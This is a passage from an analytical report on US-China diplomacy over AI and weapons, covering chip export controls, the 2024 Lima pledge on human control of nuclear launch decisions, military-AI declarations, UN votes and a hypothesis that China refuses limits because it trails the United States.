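China's position changed less than the contrast between Geneva and September suggests. It attended the Geneva talks while the export controls were in force, so it had not made their removal a condition for meeting. The reported condition applied to discussing safety at the meeting. In 2026 China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel without any public concession on chips, but nobody outside the talks knows whether its officials are now willing to discuss dangerous capabilities in detail.

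Greer's statement that chips were excluded also comes from the American side. Beijing does not appear to have endorsed the exclusion, and He Lifeng can raise chips with the same American officials under another item of the trade agenda. In a July video call, he complained to Bessent about recent trade curbs, according to a Global Times headline. The Fudan University researchers still regarded chips as the most practical test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. Beijing's demand on chips may have moved to a different part of the negotiations.

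Still, China's public statements did change. China publicly protested American restrictions in its 2024 readout, but not in its September 2026 list of results. In November, days after Washington had tightened the restrictions again, China continued to call for cooperation on AI safety.

One possible reason is that Chinese models were much closer to the frontier in 2026 than at the time of Geneva, and a more confident government might feel less need to demand help before talking. But the restrictions apply mainly to chips, where China remained far behind.

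Trivium China and MLex describe what amounts to a policy of self-reliance, which a country can adopt long before it reaches parity. That policy explains Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for the H200 better than it explains its silence about all US controls, because Chinese developers still depended on better American chips that they rented abroad. Washington has now restricted such rentals, so chips may again become a more urgent subject for Beijing.

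New dangers, above all Mythos, help explain why AI returned to the agenda in the spring of 2026. An incident channel is a sensible response to fear of such models. According to a Nikkei report cited by Stanciuc, the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents in September, and to ask companies in both countries to share information about threats. But fear of American models could just as well have made China press harder for chips to build its own defences.

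Trade diplomacy best explains why China did not press the issue of chips. In September the two governments were also settling a reciprocal tariff cut covering $30 billion of goods and extending their trade truce to 10 January 2027. A public quarrel over chips could have jeopardized those gains, while an AI dialogue gave both presidents another result to announce. China's Commerce Ministry treated AI as part of the trade consultations, as one would expect if the wider economic relationship mattered more to China.

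Concern about the dangers of AI probably put AI on the agenda, and trade interests probably kept the argument over chips out of the talks. The narrower gap may also have helped, but the evidence for this is weaker. The end of the truce could help separate the two main explanations. If the truce collapses and Beijing keeps the incident channel and the dialogue going, fear of AI is probably an important motive. If Beijing suspends them along with the tariff talks to pressure Washington, they were mainly part of the trade deal.

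## Human control of nuclear weapons and other military uses

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only specific limit on AI use that appears in both governments' readouts. The promise is rated as having "no effect" on China's catch-up, but it could still bind China's armed forces.

### The Lima statement

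The two governments published separate readouts, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). The readouts match on nuclear weapons but not on other military uses of AI.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Maintain "human control over the decision to use" them | The same words |
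| Other military AI | Consider the risks and develop it in "a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing |
| AI in general | Address risks, improve safety, cooperate and promote AI for good | Cooperate and promote AI for good |

The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang of Xinhua also lacks the sentence missing from the second row, so translation does not explain the gap. Beijing is very unlikely to have disliked the phrase. It had asked major powers to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI in its own 2023 Initiative, and it did so again in an arms control white paper published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in November 2025. It may have preferred not to record a shared commitment with Washington on weapons in general.

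Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never before made this statement about human control of nuclear weapons, according to the American Presidency Project's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). In June 1998, the two countries had made another promise about nuclear weapons that nobody could check, declaring that they would not target them at each other.

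Sullivan was concerned that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and he called the statement a place to start. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He also had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would act on the statement.

MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* reports that Xi used the same meeting to attack American export controls, which he called "small yard, high fences". He still agreed to the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, without getting the relief from chip export controls that Chinese officials had reportedly demanded in Geneva.

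### Why Beijing had held back

Two years before Lima, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise. In a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they said they would keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement, but neither did so at the time.

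China had other opportunities to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. Before the Woodside summit of November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge not to let AI control nuclear warheads, but the summit produced no such pledge. In July 2024 Beijing suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. At a military AI summit in Seoul that September, it declined to endorse the outcome document, which repeated the 2022 wording on human control of nuclear weapons.

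In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether China's stance had changed since Seoul. He would not speak for Beijing but said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

The wording may explain part of the change. The Seoul document called for human involvement in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. China could have rejected the first and accepted the second without changing its policy. It may also have objected to something else in the Seoul document, or preferred a statement between two presidents to a text drafted by American allies.

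China's position in the AI race is a poor explanation for its promise on human control of nuclear weapons. Its models were catching up quickly in 2024, but the promise would not have required it to give up any chips or training runs at any point that year.

### What "the decision to use" leaves open

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) involves much more than the order to launch. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists systems for watching for attacks, planning, deciding, managing forces and carrying out commands. The table compares how much of this each of the two promises covers, though neither text defines its terms.

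| Stage | What AI might do | Lima statement | 2022 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Judge whether a signal is a missile | No limit | Humans stay involved where this is critical to the decision |
| Advice | Rank targets or recommend a response | No limit | The same |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | A human must control it | A human must control it |
| Execution | Pass on the order and release the weapons | Unclear | Humans stay involved where this is critical |

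Early warning matters because a leader can keep control of the decision to launch and still act on a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. The Lima wording would allow a government to replace an officer in Petrov's position with an AI system, as long as a human still gave the order to fire.

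AI trained for this work would have few real attacks to learn from, so good results in simulations might not carry over to a crisis. RSIS adds that an enemy could tamper with the training data, perhaps making the system ignore certain threats. A commander under pressure may also trust a machine's recommendation because it seems more objective than a colleague's. If AI presents one option and gives a president four minutes to accept it, a human still makes the decision but may have little real control over it.

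The statement also leaves open which human must decide, and when. A president could delegate authority to a local commander in a crisis without involving AI. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the 1980s, was meant to pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. This would comply with the Lima wording, because the crew would make the final choice. A fully automatic version would seem to violate it, but its owner could argue that a human had made the decision in advance by switching the system on.

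### Who gave up more

There is no sign that either government wanted to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States already had its 2022 pledge, and in October 2024 the White House barred government agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The Lima statement was therefore less demanding for the United States than its own rules.

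China also had its own reasons to keep humans in charge. The Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces, and a machine that could launch by itself would weaken that control. Beijing promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. A force built to retaliate after an attack depends less on instant decisions than one built to fire before enemy missiles land.

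Still, China has fewer warheads than the United States and might one day have more reason to regret forgoing automation. In 2024 China had between 500 and 600 warheads by most outside estimates, while the American military stockpile held about 3,700. If a surprise attack destroyed nine in ten on either side, the United States would have about 370 left and China 50 or 60. Missile defences might stop some of those, and Beijing complains in its white paper that the planned American "Golden Dome" defence undermines strategic stability. A guaranteed automatic response would be more useful to a country with these worries. The Pentagon's reports describe China as preparing to launch on warning of an attack, which would leave its leaders only minutes to decide.

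But China can protect its deterrent in other ways. It can make its communications harder to destroy, use AI to detect attacks sooner, and build more missiles, since it has refused to limit its arsenal. In nuclear terms, China probably gives up slightly more than the United States under the statement, but neither gives up much. If AI ever became good enough to improve decisions about using nuclear weapons, the balance might reverse, because the country with the better AI would be giving up more.

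The Lima agreement is a problem for the strong form of the parity hypothesis. Two presidents who could commit their governments agreed to a specific limit on AI while China was about six months behind, and Sullivan's questioners assumed that officials had negotiated the wording beforehand. A defender can answer that the hypothesis concerns limits on building a technology, while the agreement restricts a single use that neither side wanted. This is reasonable, but it brings the strong form closer to the weak one, which the agreement does not contradict.

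### Summits and declarations on military AI

Outside nuclear weapons, China has sometimes endorsed broad principles and sometimes declined texts that looked much like them. The American position has changed more.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague "Call to Action", February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Did not endorse | Led it |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | In favour |
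| Seoul "Blueprint for Action", September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| A Coruña "Pathways to Action", February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. Each summit produced a document with no legal force. More than 50 countries endorsed the first and more than 60 the second, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Of the 85 countries that attended in A Coruña, only 40 had endorsed the third by late February 2026.

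An expert commission attached to the summits had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear launch decisions, but the A Coruña document left out the recommendation. RSIS called the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague, and published a revised version with its first endorsers that November. More than 50 countries have since joined. They agree to review weapons under international law, test systems, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also contained the 2022 formula on human control of nuclear weapons, but the revised one does not. By staying out, China therefore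 declined these safety practices, but not a commitment to human control of nuclear use.

China's delegate in A Coruña was Li Chijiang, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the ministry's account, in which Li urged countries to keep weapons under human control and give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage". Li also said China would keep bringing AI into its armed forces but would not enter an arms race. The account gives no reason why China declined to sign the declaration.

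Jin Liang, a reporter for the state newspaper Beijing Daily, did offer an explanation, calling the principles vague and complaining that they did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that had moved early. Jin wrote that China was rapidly catching up in military AI and needed room for its own research, development and deployment. This is very close to Beijing's reasoning under the parity hypothesis.

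Jin's argument is weaker evidence for the parity hypothesis than it looks. Jin is a journalist, and the article also describes the declaration as lacking practical binding force. If so, it could not have held China back. Jin may reasonably have feared that loose principles would harden into rules, but the article attributes a similar motive to Washington, the fear that rules would erode its lead. If both countries refuse rules to protect their positions, the refusal doesn't depend on being behind.

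The dates also give the hypothesis little support. China endorsed the Hague document in February 2023, before it had any model close to GPT-4, and declined to endorse the Seoul document when its models were much closer to the frontier. Civilian models are only a rough guide to military AI, but by that measure China became less willing to endorse such documents as the gap narrowed.

In its white paper, China objects to who writes the rules. It rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" standards drawn up by blocs of countries and wants the United Nations to take the central role. This objection explains China's absence from the American declaration better than its REAIM record, since China had joined the REAIM series a year and a half before the Seoul summit.

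### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had proposed. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying so. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Of the nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

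Britain, France and the United States had promised human control of nuclear weapons in 2022, but they voted against a resolution demanding it. They objected that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. China, which had promised human control in Lima, abstained, and RSIS describes its reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers.

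Nuclear-armed states are willing to promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they are much less willing to accept outside demands about everything that leads up to the decision. India's delegate explained this distinction most clearly, telling the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons but that AI might improve the systems around that decision, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

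The text had weaknesses. Switzerland voted for it but said it did not address what human control of nuclear weapons requires. Egypt, another supporter, regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, which "elected to turn their back" anyway.

Having nuclear weapons predicts these votes much better than being behind in AI. The United States, which leads in AI, voted no, as did Britain and France, which do not lead. China abstained, which was slightly milder than the American vote. Since no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, it is hard to attribute China's abstention to its being behind in AI.

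A second resolution that day dealt with military AI more broadly and called mainly for three days of informal discussions in Geneva. It passed by 167 to 5, with five abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States among the opponents. It does not list China as opposing or abstaining, so China voted in favour unless it was absent.

The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that this time the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The discussions would not have limited anyone's weapons, so China gave up nothing by supporting them. But the leading state objected to limits in general.

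### The autonomous weapons China would ban

China says it wants a ban on some autonomous weapons. In April 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its 2022 working paper for talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and would prohibit only the second kind. It gives the unacceptable ones five basic characteristics:

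- They carry enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what humans expect.

If a weapon must meet all five tests to be banned, almost nothing qualifies. A drone that circles over a battlefield, finding and attacking enemy radars without human approval, fails the third test if its operator can call it back, and the fourth because it attacks only radars. China could build such drones in large numbers and still honour the ban. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop or aim, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

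The American position is nearly the reverse. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The radar-hunting drone clearly meets this definition. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use. The United States has long opposed a new treaty to ban them.

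Neither country would have to give up much under its own position. China proposes to ban a category that includes almost no weapons, while the United States defines a broad category but permits the weapons in it under supervision. Many other governments want more attention to the problem. In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's First Committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

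China's definition leaves room for almost any weapon its engineers might develop. That is useful to a country that is catching up, but a country that was ahead would have the same freedom. Beijing goes further in the white paper, calling for all relevant weapons systems to remain under human control and for humans to bear ultimate responsibility. It does not define control there, so the 2022 paper remains the better guide to what it would prohibit.

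### What was agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne quotes two versions of it from the interview. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

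These are very different promises. Taken literally, the first would rule out weapons that the United States already has. The Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since 1980, can track and shoot down incoming missiles automatically because a sailor might react too slowly. Bessent presumably meant the second, which would restrict little. Political leaders and generals already decide when to start major operations, and a human could still approve an attack in which thousands of drones then chose their own targets.

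"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", the word in the Lima statement. Someone who receives a notification is arguably involved. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding, which is plausible because neither country would have to change its plans.

Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no such agreement. It reports only Xi's general call for AI to stay under human control, without mentioning weapons or military operations. In the same account, Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

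Bessent may have turned Xi's general sentence into a specific military commitment. An American official looking for achievements could easily read more into Beijing's standard phrase than Xi meant. It is also odd that a treasury secretary gave the news in a television interview, since the Pentagon would normally handle rules for military operations.

Alternatively, Xi did agree and Beijing chose not to publish it. That seems to have happened with the sentence on military AI in Lima, which appeared only in the American readout. So China's silence is not a denial, and the content is close to what it has already said in the white paper and in A Coruña.

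The Shenzhen understanding deserves less weight than the Lima one, because an American official could quote China's own published words on Lima back to Beijing, but only Bessent's on Shenzhen. The Shenzhen understanding scores "no effect" on China's catch-up even if both presidents meant it. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and a matching sentence in both readouts would confirm that there is an agreement.

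### Whether nuclear use is a class of one

McGuire welcomed the Lima statement but thought it was probably "a class of one". He sees no other military capability in which Washington and Beijing would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. He concludes that the statement is not a template for AI safety agreements, which would probably constrain China's AI development.

The record since 2024 mostly supports him, though he is too generous in one respect. The two countries have promised only to keep AI in their nuclear forces from making one decision, and they remain free to use it for warning, planning and communications. The United States voted against the UN resolution partly because it wanted recognition of those uses.

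Neither China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons nor the Shenzhen understanding is a second example of a government giving up an advantage. The proposed ban covers systems that hardly anyone would want, and the Shenzhen understanding probably lets AI do everything except start a major operation on its own.

An older agreement shows that China and the United States can give up a usable weapon. Both are parties to the CCW protocol that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. China had displayed a portable one at arms fairs in 1995, the year governments adopted the protocol. It was then much further behind the United States in military technology than it is today. But blinding lasers would not have decided a war, and both governments expect AI to matter far more.

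A harder test would be a promise by the United States and China not to use AI agents to break into each other's nuclear command systems. This would make both countries safer, because an intrusion during a crisis could look like the start of an attack or accidentally disable a warning system. But both would give up a potential source of valuable intelligence, and the United States would probably give up more because it has the stronger hacking models. If Washington proposed such a rule and Beijing accepted, it would be the second member of McGuire's class, but it would still leave China free to build chips and train larger models.

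## Whether China has been offered a binding limit, and what it has refused

The fourth premise of the parity hypothesis is that China has declined limits that would slow its catch-up. But China can only decline a limit that someone has offered, and the two governments' published accounts of their talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen, mention no such offer. The clearest refusals of limits on AI in the autumn of 2026 came from Washington, and China's best-documented refusal concerns nuclear weapons.

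### What Washington has proposed

The most concrete American proposal was the incident channel, which Beijing accepted within days. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Greer confirmed after the September summit that there were "no specific new AI developments". Neither the incident channel nor the exchange of testing methods that Bessent later hoped for would have required China to delay or cancel a model.

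The table shows the closest thing to an offer for each of the limits that could slow China down.

| Limit | Closest thing to an offer | Who made it | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Draft treaties, such as the one with a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations | Researchers | No official response on record |
| Slower frontier development | Amodei's essay of September 2026 | The head of an American company | Criticised it and asked for a UN-led process |
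| Mandatory testing | The Bletchley statement on testing, which had no pass mark | Ten governments and the European Union | Did not join |
| Chip inspection or tracking | Rules and bills on exported chips | American officials and members of Congress | Objected to possible backdoors |

The Seoul plan for risk thresholds might one day have led to a real limit, but it set none.

Washington may have privately offered China a binding limit. But if Beijing had rejected such an offer, American officials would have had good reason to mention it, since several of them argue publicly that China will not cooperate.

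### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed. Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. But he also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

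That package would have been worse for China than a freeze, because both countries would have slowed down but only China would have lost access to chips. A country level with the United States would probably refuse those terms too, so a Chinese refusal would be weak evidence about the effect of being behind. Lizzi Lee, quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), described how this looks from Beijing by asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's computing power.

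Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, responded on 14 September by condemning fearmongering and "vicious competition", as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A Bloomberg reporter then asked Guo to elaborate, and Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) reproduces his answer. Guo said that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly governments had to improve their safeguards against losing control of it. He added that a few countries or companies could not find an effective solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He did not say whether China would slow down.

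Beijing could easily have welcomed the slowdown, rejected the chip restrictions and left Trump to say no. Dodge and Hochberg would have predicted something like that, since they expect China to promote limits to hold back the United States. Beijing may have distrusted Amodei too much to endorse any part of the plan. It may also have seen little benefit in slowing American companies whose models Chinese developers learn from.

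On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired it, said AI capabilities should develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. His statement comes close to a government request for a slowdown, though he named no threshold or date. Amodei proposed narrower agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for countries to verify each other's commitments (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

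The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation and equal attention to development and security. Neither country offered to slow down, and only Kratsios argued against doing so.

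### What the leading state has refused

Trump has been even blunter. On 13 September he played down the calls for a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI, wins". Nine days later he told the UN General Assembly the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that on the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

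A few hours later Xi, standing beside Trump, said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to boundaries. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) likewise contrasted Trump's position with Xi's.

According to The Straits Times, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That reason matters most for the parity hypothesis because the leading state was resisting limits to stay ahead, whereas the hypothesis is that a trailing state refuses them to catch up.

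Trump repeated his opposition in Shenzhen on 19 November, though news reports differ on a key word. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which would leave room for a deal between two countries. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), based on White House pool reports, has "robust regulation" instead, which would rule out strict limits of any kind. Both report him saying that the United States will not allow anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

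On the same trip, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He did not name any. He seems to accept guardrails as an idea but not as rules American companies would have to follow.

Given Washington's position, we can infer almost nothing about China from the lack of an agreement. Whether Beijing would be 80% or 5% likely to accept a common ceiling on training compute, the two governments will have no ceiling if Washington never proposes one. The parity hypothesis is therefore untested on this point, and its supporters cannot count the missing agreement as confirmation.

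Assuming that China would refuse a limit can also prevent anyone from finding out whether it would. In September, Bessent rejected a pause on the grounds that China would not pause. Johnson, by contrast, proposed a missile freeze to Moscow in 1964, so the Soviet Union had a specific offer to reject.

### What Xi's appeals cost him

Xi has called for coordination on AI safety when Washington was almost certain to reject any strict limit. The expected cost of such a call is roughly

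q × c

where q is the chance that Washington accepts and c is what the resulting limit would cost China. If a limit would set China back by ten months and the chance of acceptance is 2%, the expected cost is about six days. At 40% it would be four months.

Xi has so far proposed no threshold, inspection or deadline, so even an enthusiastic American response would not have committed him to much. In his July speech in Shanghai, he went a little further by asking for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes, but common standards would not necessarily stop anyone from training a model.

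Roytburg points out that these appeals also let Beijing present itself as the responsible power. Xi could have given the speech in Shenzhen whether he sincerely wanted limits or only wanted the credit. Roytburg adds that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so his talk of safety may also have been part of a bargain.

A specific proposal would be more informative, even if Trump rejected it. A later president might accept it, and American supporters of a slowdown could quote it in the meantime. China would send the strongest signal by holding back one of its own models without waiting for Washington.

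### Nuclear arms control

Trump has sought a nuclear reduction treaty with China and Russia since his first term. Beijing has consistently refused to join three-way talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said China would happily join the next day if the United States came down to its level, but added that he knew this would not happen.

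The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks nuclear arsenals, published these estimates for January 2025:

| Country | Military stockpile | Retired, awaiting dismantling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 1,150 | 5,459 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,477 | 5,177 |
| China | 600 | 0 | 600 |

China's arsenal is growing. In December 2025 the Pentagon still expected it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

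New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. China's Foreign Ministry called the expiry regrettable but said that Chinese forces were not on the same scale, and that China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. This response is about as close as Beijing comes to stating the parity hypothesis.

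But the hypothesis explains only part of the refusal. If China had joined under a common ceiling of 1,550, it could have more than doubled its arsenal before reaching the limit. The weak form of the hypothesis doesn't explain why China would reject a ceiling that high. The strong form explains the refusal better, because China declined even to negotiate.

Secrecy may be another reason for China's refusal. New START allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and a country with few missiles has more to fear if a rival learns where they are. China would therefore have reason to refuse inspectors even if it had no plans to build more warheads. This concern might weaken as its arsenal grew, which could also make Beijing more cooperative near parity.

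Fu's condition also differs from simply waiting to catch up. It required the leader to come down to the trailing state's level, which would have created a common ceiling much like the one Gromyko proposed in 1962. China expected Washington to reject the condition, but the limit would have bound China as well.

China may have softened its usual condition for joining nuclear arms control, which is that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set out no steps towards limits on their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi said that nuclear weapons should eventually be destroyed, but did not mention the condition.

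That morning Trump had told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons. By his account, China said "okay" but asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own. Taking the 2,000 from the military stockpile would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times as many as China. If retired warheads counted, the United States could make almost three-quarters of the cut by dismantling weapons it had already withdrawn.

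Either way, China would be stopping well below the American level and giving up the growth that the Pentagon expects. If Beijing really made that offer, it would contradict the weak form of the hypothesis, at least for nuclear weapons. But the only evidence is Trump's paraphrase in a television interview, and nothing in the joint statement supports it. Trump also said that such a reduction would be hard for him to do, so here again the leading state was reluctant.

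China's suspension of bilateral talks is weaker evidence for the hypothesis. Chinese and American officials last held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. Beijing declined to follow them up and announced the suspension in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Taiwan may have been an excuse, but the dispute over it would continue after parity. Despite this dispute, officials from both countries met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

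Those allegations concern a limit that China accepted while it was far behind. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, when it had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000. It had hurried to finish a final series of tests before signing, and neither country has ratified the treaty. Still, a ban on testing makes it harder to improve warheads, particularly for the country with less test data. The ban would rate as having at least "some effect" on the scale used for AI commitments. If the American allegations are true, China has since broken that commitment.

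How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. The same leaders would make the decision and might have the same worries about inspectors. But China has about a sixth as many warheads as the United States, while its best AI models are only months behind. Asking the United States to "come down to our level" would therefore be a much smaller demand in AI, and could mean an American pause of less than a year. Governments also own their warheads and keep them secret, whereas private companies own most large data centres and use them mainly for civilian work.

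Beijing publicly claims an exemption in nuclear talks because its forces are small, whereas in AI it calls for rules that cover everyone and asks for a larger part in writing them. Its 2024 suspension of nuclear talks over US arms sales to Taiwan may be the most useful precedent, since a large sale could also interrupt an AI agreement, however fair its terms were.

### What Beijing might accept or reject

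Chinese officials readily endorse human control, UN-led rules and stronger precautions at home. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. On 14 September Chinese authorities published the third version of a national AI safety framework, with an updated list of risks and advice on handling them. These steps suggest the government takes the dangers seriously, but they do not show which limits it would accept alongside the United States.

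In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said many AI companies used distillation, and accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly. An enforced ban on distillation would have a "direct effect" on China's catch-up, so this response is the closest Chinese officials have come to rejecting an AI limit with such an effect. But the agencies made an accusation and did not offer an agreement, and a company level with its rivals might also defend distillation.

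China has also objected to chip tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing later had similar worries about the testing requirement for the H200.

The lawmakers' proposals also covered chips exported to other countries, but the US government would have controlled both the tracking and the testing. A shared register run by a neutral body would address only part of the objection, because it could still expose smuggled chips.

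It is harder to predict whether China would accept foreign inspection of data centres, but it has accepted inspectors in other industries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997, international inspectors regularly visit Chinese chemical plants. In the test ban negotiations, China wanted two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council to approve any on-site inspection, while the United States wanted a simple majority. They settled on 30 votes. China might well approach data centres as it did the test ban, accepting inspections in principle but bargaining hard over who could order them.

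Some Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. In October 2023 Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin joined Western colleagues in asking governments to monitor large data centres and require independent audits of frontier developers. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they and others proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. China was then more than a year behind, and a ban on self-improvement could have denied it one way to catch up.

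## Whether being behind explains China's choices

The fifth premise of the parity hypothesis is that China declines limits because it is behind. At least four other causes could produce the same conduct: distrust of arms control, a wish for standing among developing countries, a wish for better chips, and concern about AI itself. Being behind explains China's complaints about chips well, but its refusals less well, because China has also refused to limit a weapon in which it was ahead.

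### Distrust of arms control

From 1842, Britain and other powers forced a weaker China to sign what the Chinese call the "unequal treaties". These opened its ports, ceded territory such as Hong Kong and exempted foreigners from Chinese courts. A government that teaches this history has reason to be suspicious when a stronger country proposes a treaty, especially one that would let in foreign inspectors.

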